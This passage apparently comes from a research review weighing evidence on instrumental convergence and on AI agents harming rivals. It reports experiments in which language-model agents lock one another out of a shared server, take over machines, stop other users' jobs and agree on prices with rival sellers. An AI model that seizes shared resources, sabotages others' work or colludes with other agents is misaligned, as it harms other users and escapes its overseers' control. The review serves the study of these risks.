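For 13 tasks, the answer showed the behaviour in the first row but not in the last, and the reverse was true for 3 tasks. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 per cent before RLVR and the preference stage to 22.4 per cent after both.

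The peak at step 200 is less certain than the later fall. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model score the same answers, and the two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the tasks at that step, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. They also checked whether the harmful tone of some prompts could explain the pattern, but removing a simple measure of tone did not change the difference between the first and last stages.

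The study is good evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more convergent behaviour, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence itself. The thesis concerns agents that pursue goals, and a model rewarded for correct sums has little use for resources or survival while solving them. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about an imaginary situation, so the final model may have become less likely to pursue convergent strategies, or only less likely to mention them.

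### Suggested, rewarded, imitated or worked out

| Experiment | How the set-up encouraged harm | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering apples | Supplied a beam but no reward for hits | Scarce and plentiful apples, short and long removals |
| Hide-and-seek | Gave the two sides opposite rewards | Strategies at successive stages of training |
| Survival simulation | Listed killing as a way to get energy | Prompts with and without a sentence calling it a game |
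| Vending-Bench Arena | Made the agents compete for customers | Different models |
| Shared server | Gave incompatible tasks and control of one machine | Different models |
| One agent per user | Supplied a tool for stopping other users' jobs | Separate agents and a single agent |
| Protecting other models | Did not encourage it | Cooperative and uncooperative partners |

Only the apple experiment changed how much an agent would gain by harming its rival while keeping the agents' goals and available actions the same, so it provides the best evidence that agents harm rivals as a means to their goals, although its agents were very simple. For language models, the strongest evidence comes from the shared server. The prompt did not mention rivals, the agents gave reasons for locking one another out, and doing so worked. But human writing describes many feuds over shared property, and a model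 could have learned both the tactic and the reasons from it.

A model that learned to ruin competitors by imitating people could still do harm. If it is imitating, its behaviour should vary with how a situation is described, whereas means-end reasoning should vary with what the agent stands to gain. Adding a single sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour in the survival simulation, which suggests that wording had a large influence there.

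Models also differed widely when given the same instructions and tools. They ranged from no takeovers per episode to about seven, and from mostly fighting over a server to almost always making peace. These results fit Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. Locking out the other agents would have helped every model finish its task, but the Mythos 5 agents usually either didn't do it or undid it.

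None of these experiments varied the agents' goals from shared to independent to opposed while holding everything else fixed. Changing the supply of apples affects how much two agents compete, and changing a partner's past behaviour affects how a model responds to that partner, but neither changes the agents' final goals. Harris and Suo varied the relation between goals in their grid experiments, but only from independent to identical.

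The experiments also provide almost no evidence on whether agents would want less capability for everyone, because none of them offered that choice. The price agreements come closest, since each seller proposed or accepted a limit that applied to all of them. But the sellers gave up one way of competing in order to earn more, and they had no reason to want worse machines or less stock.
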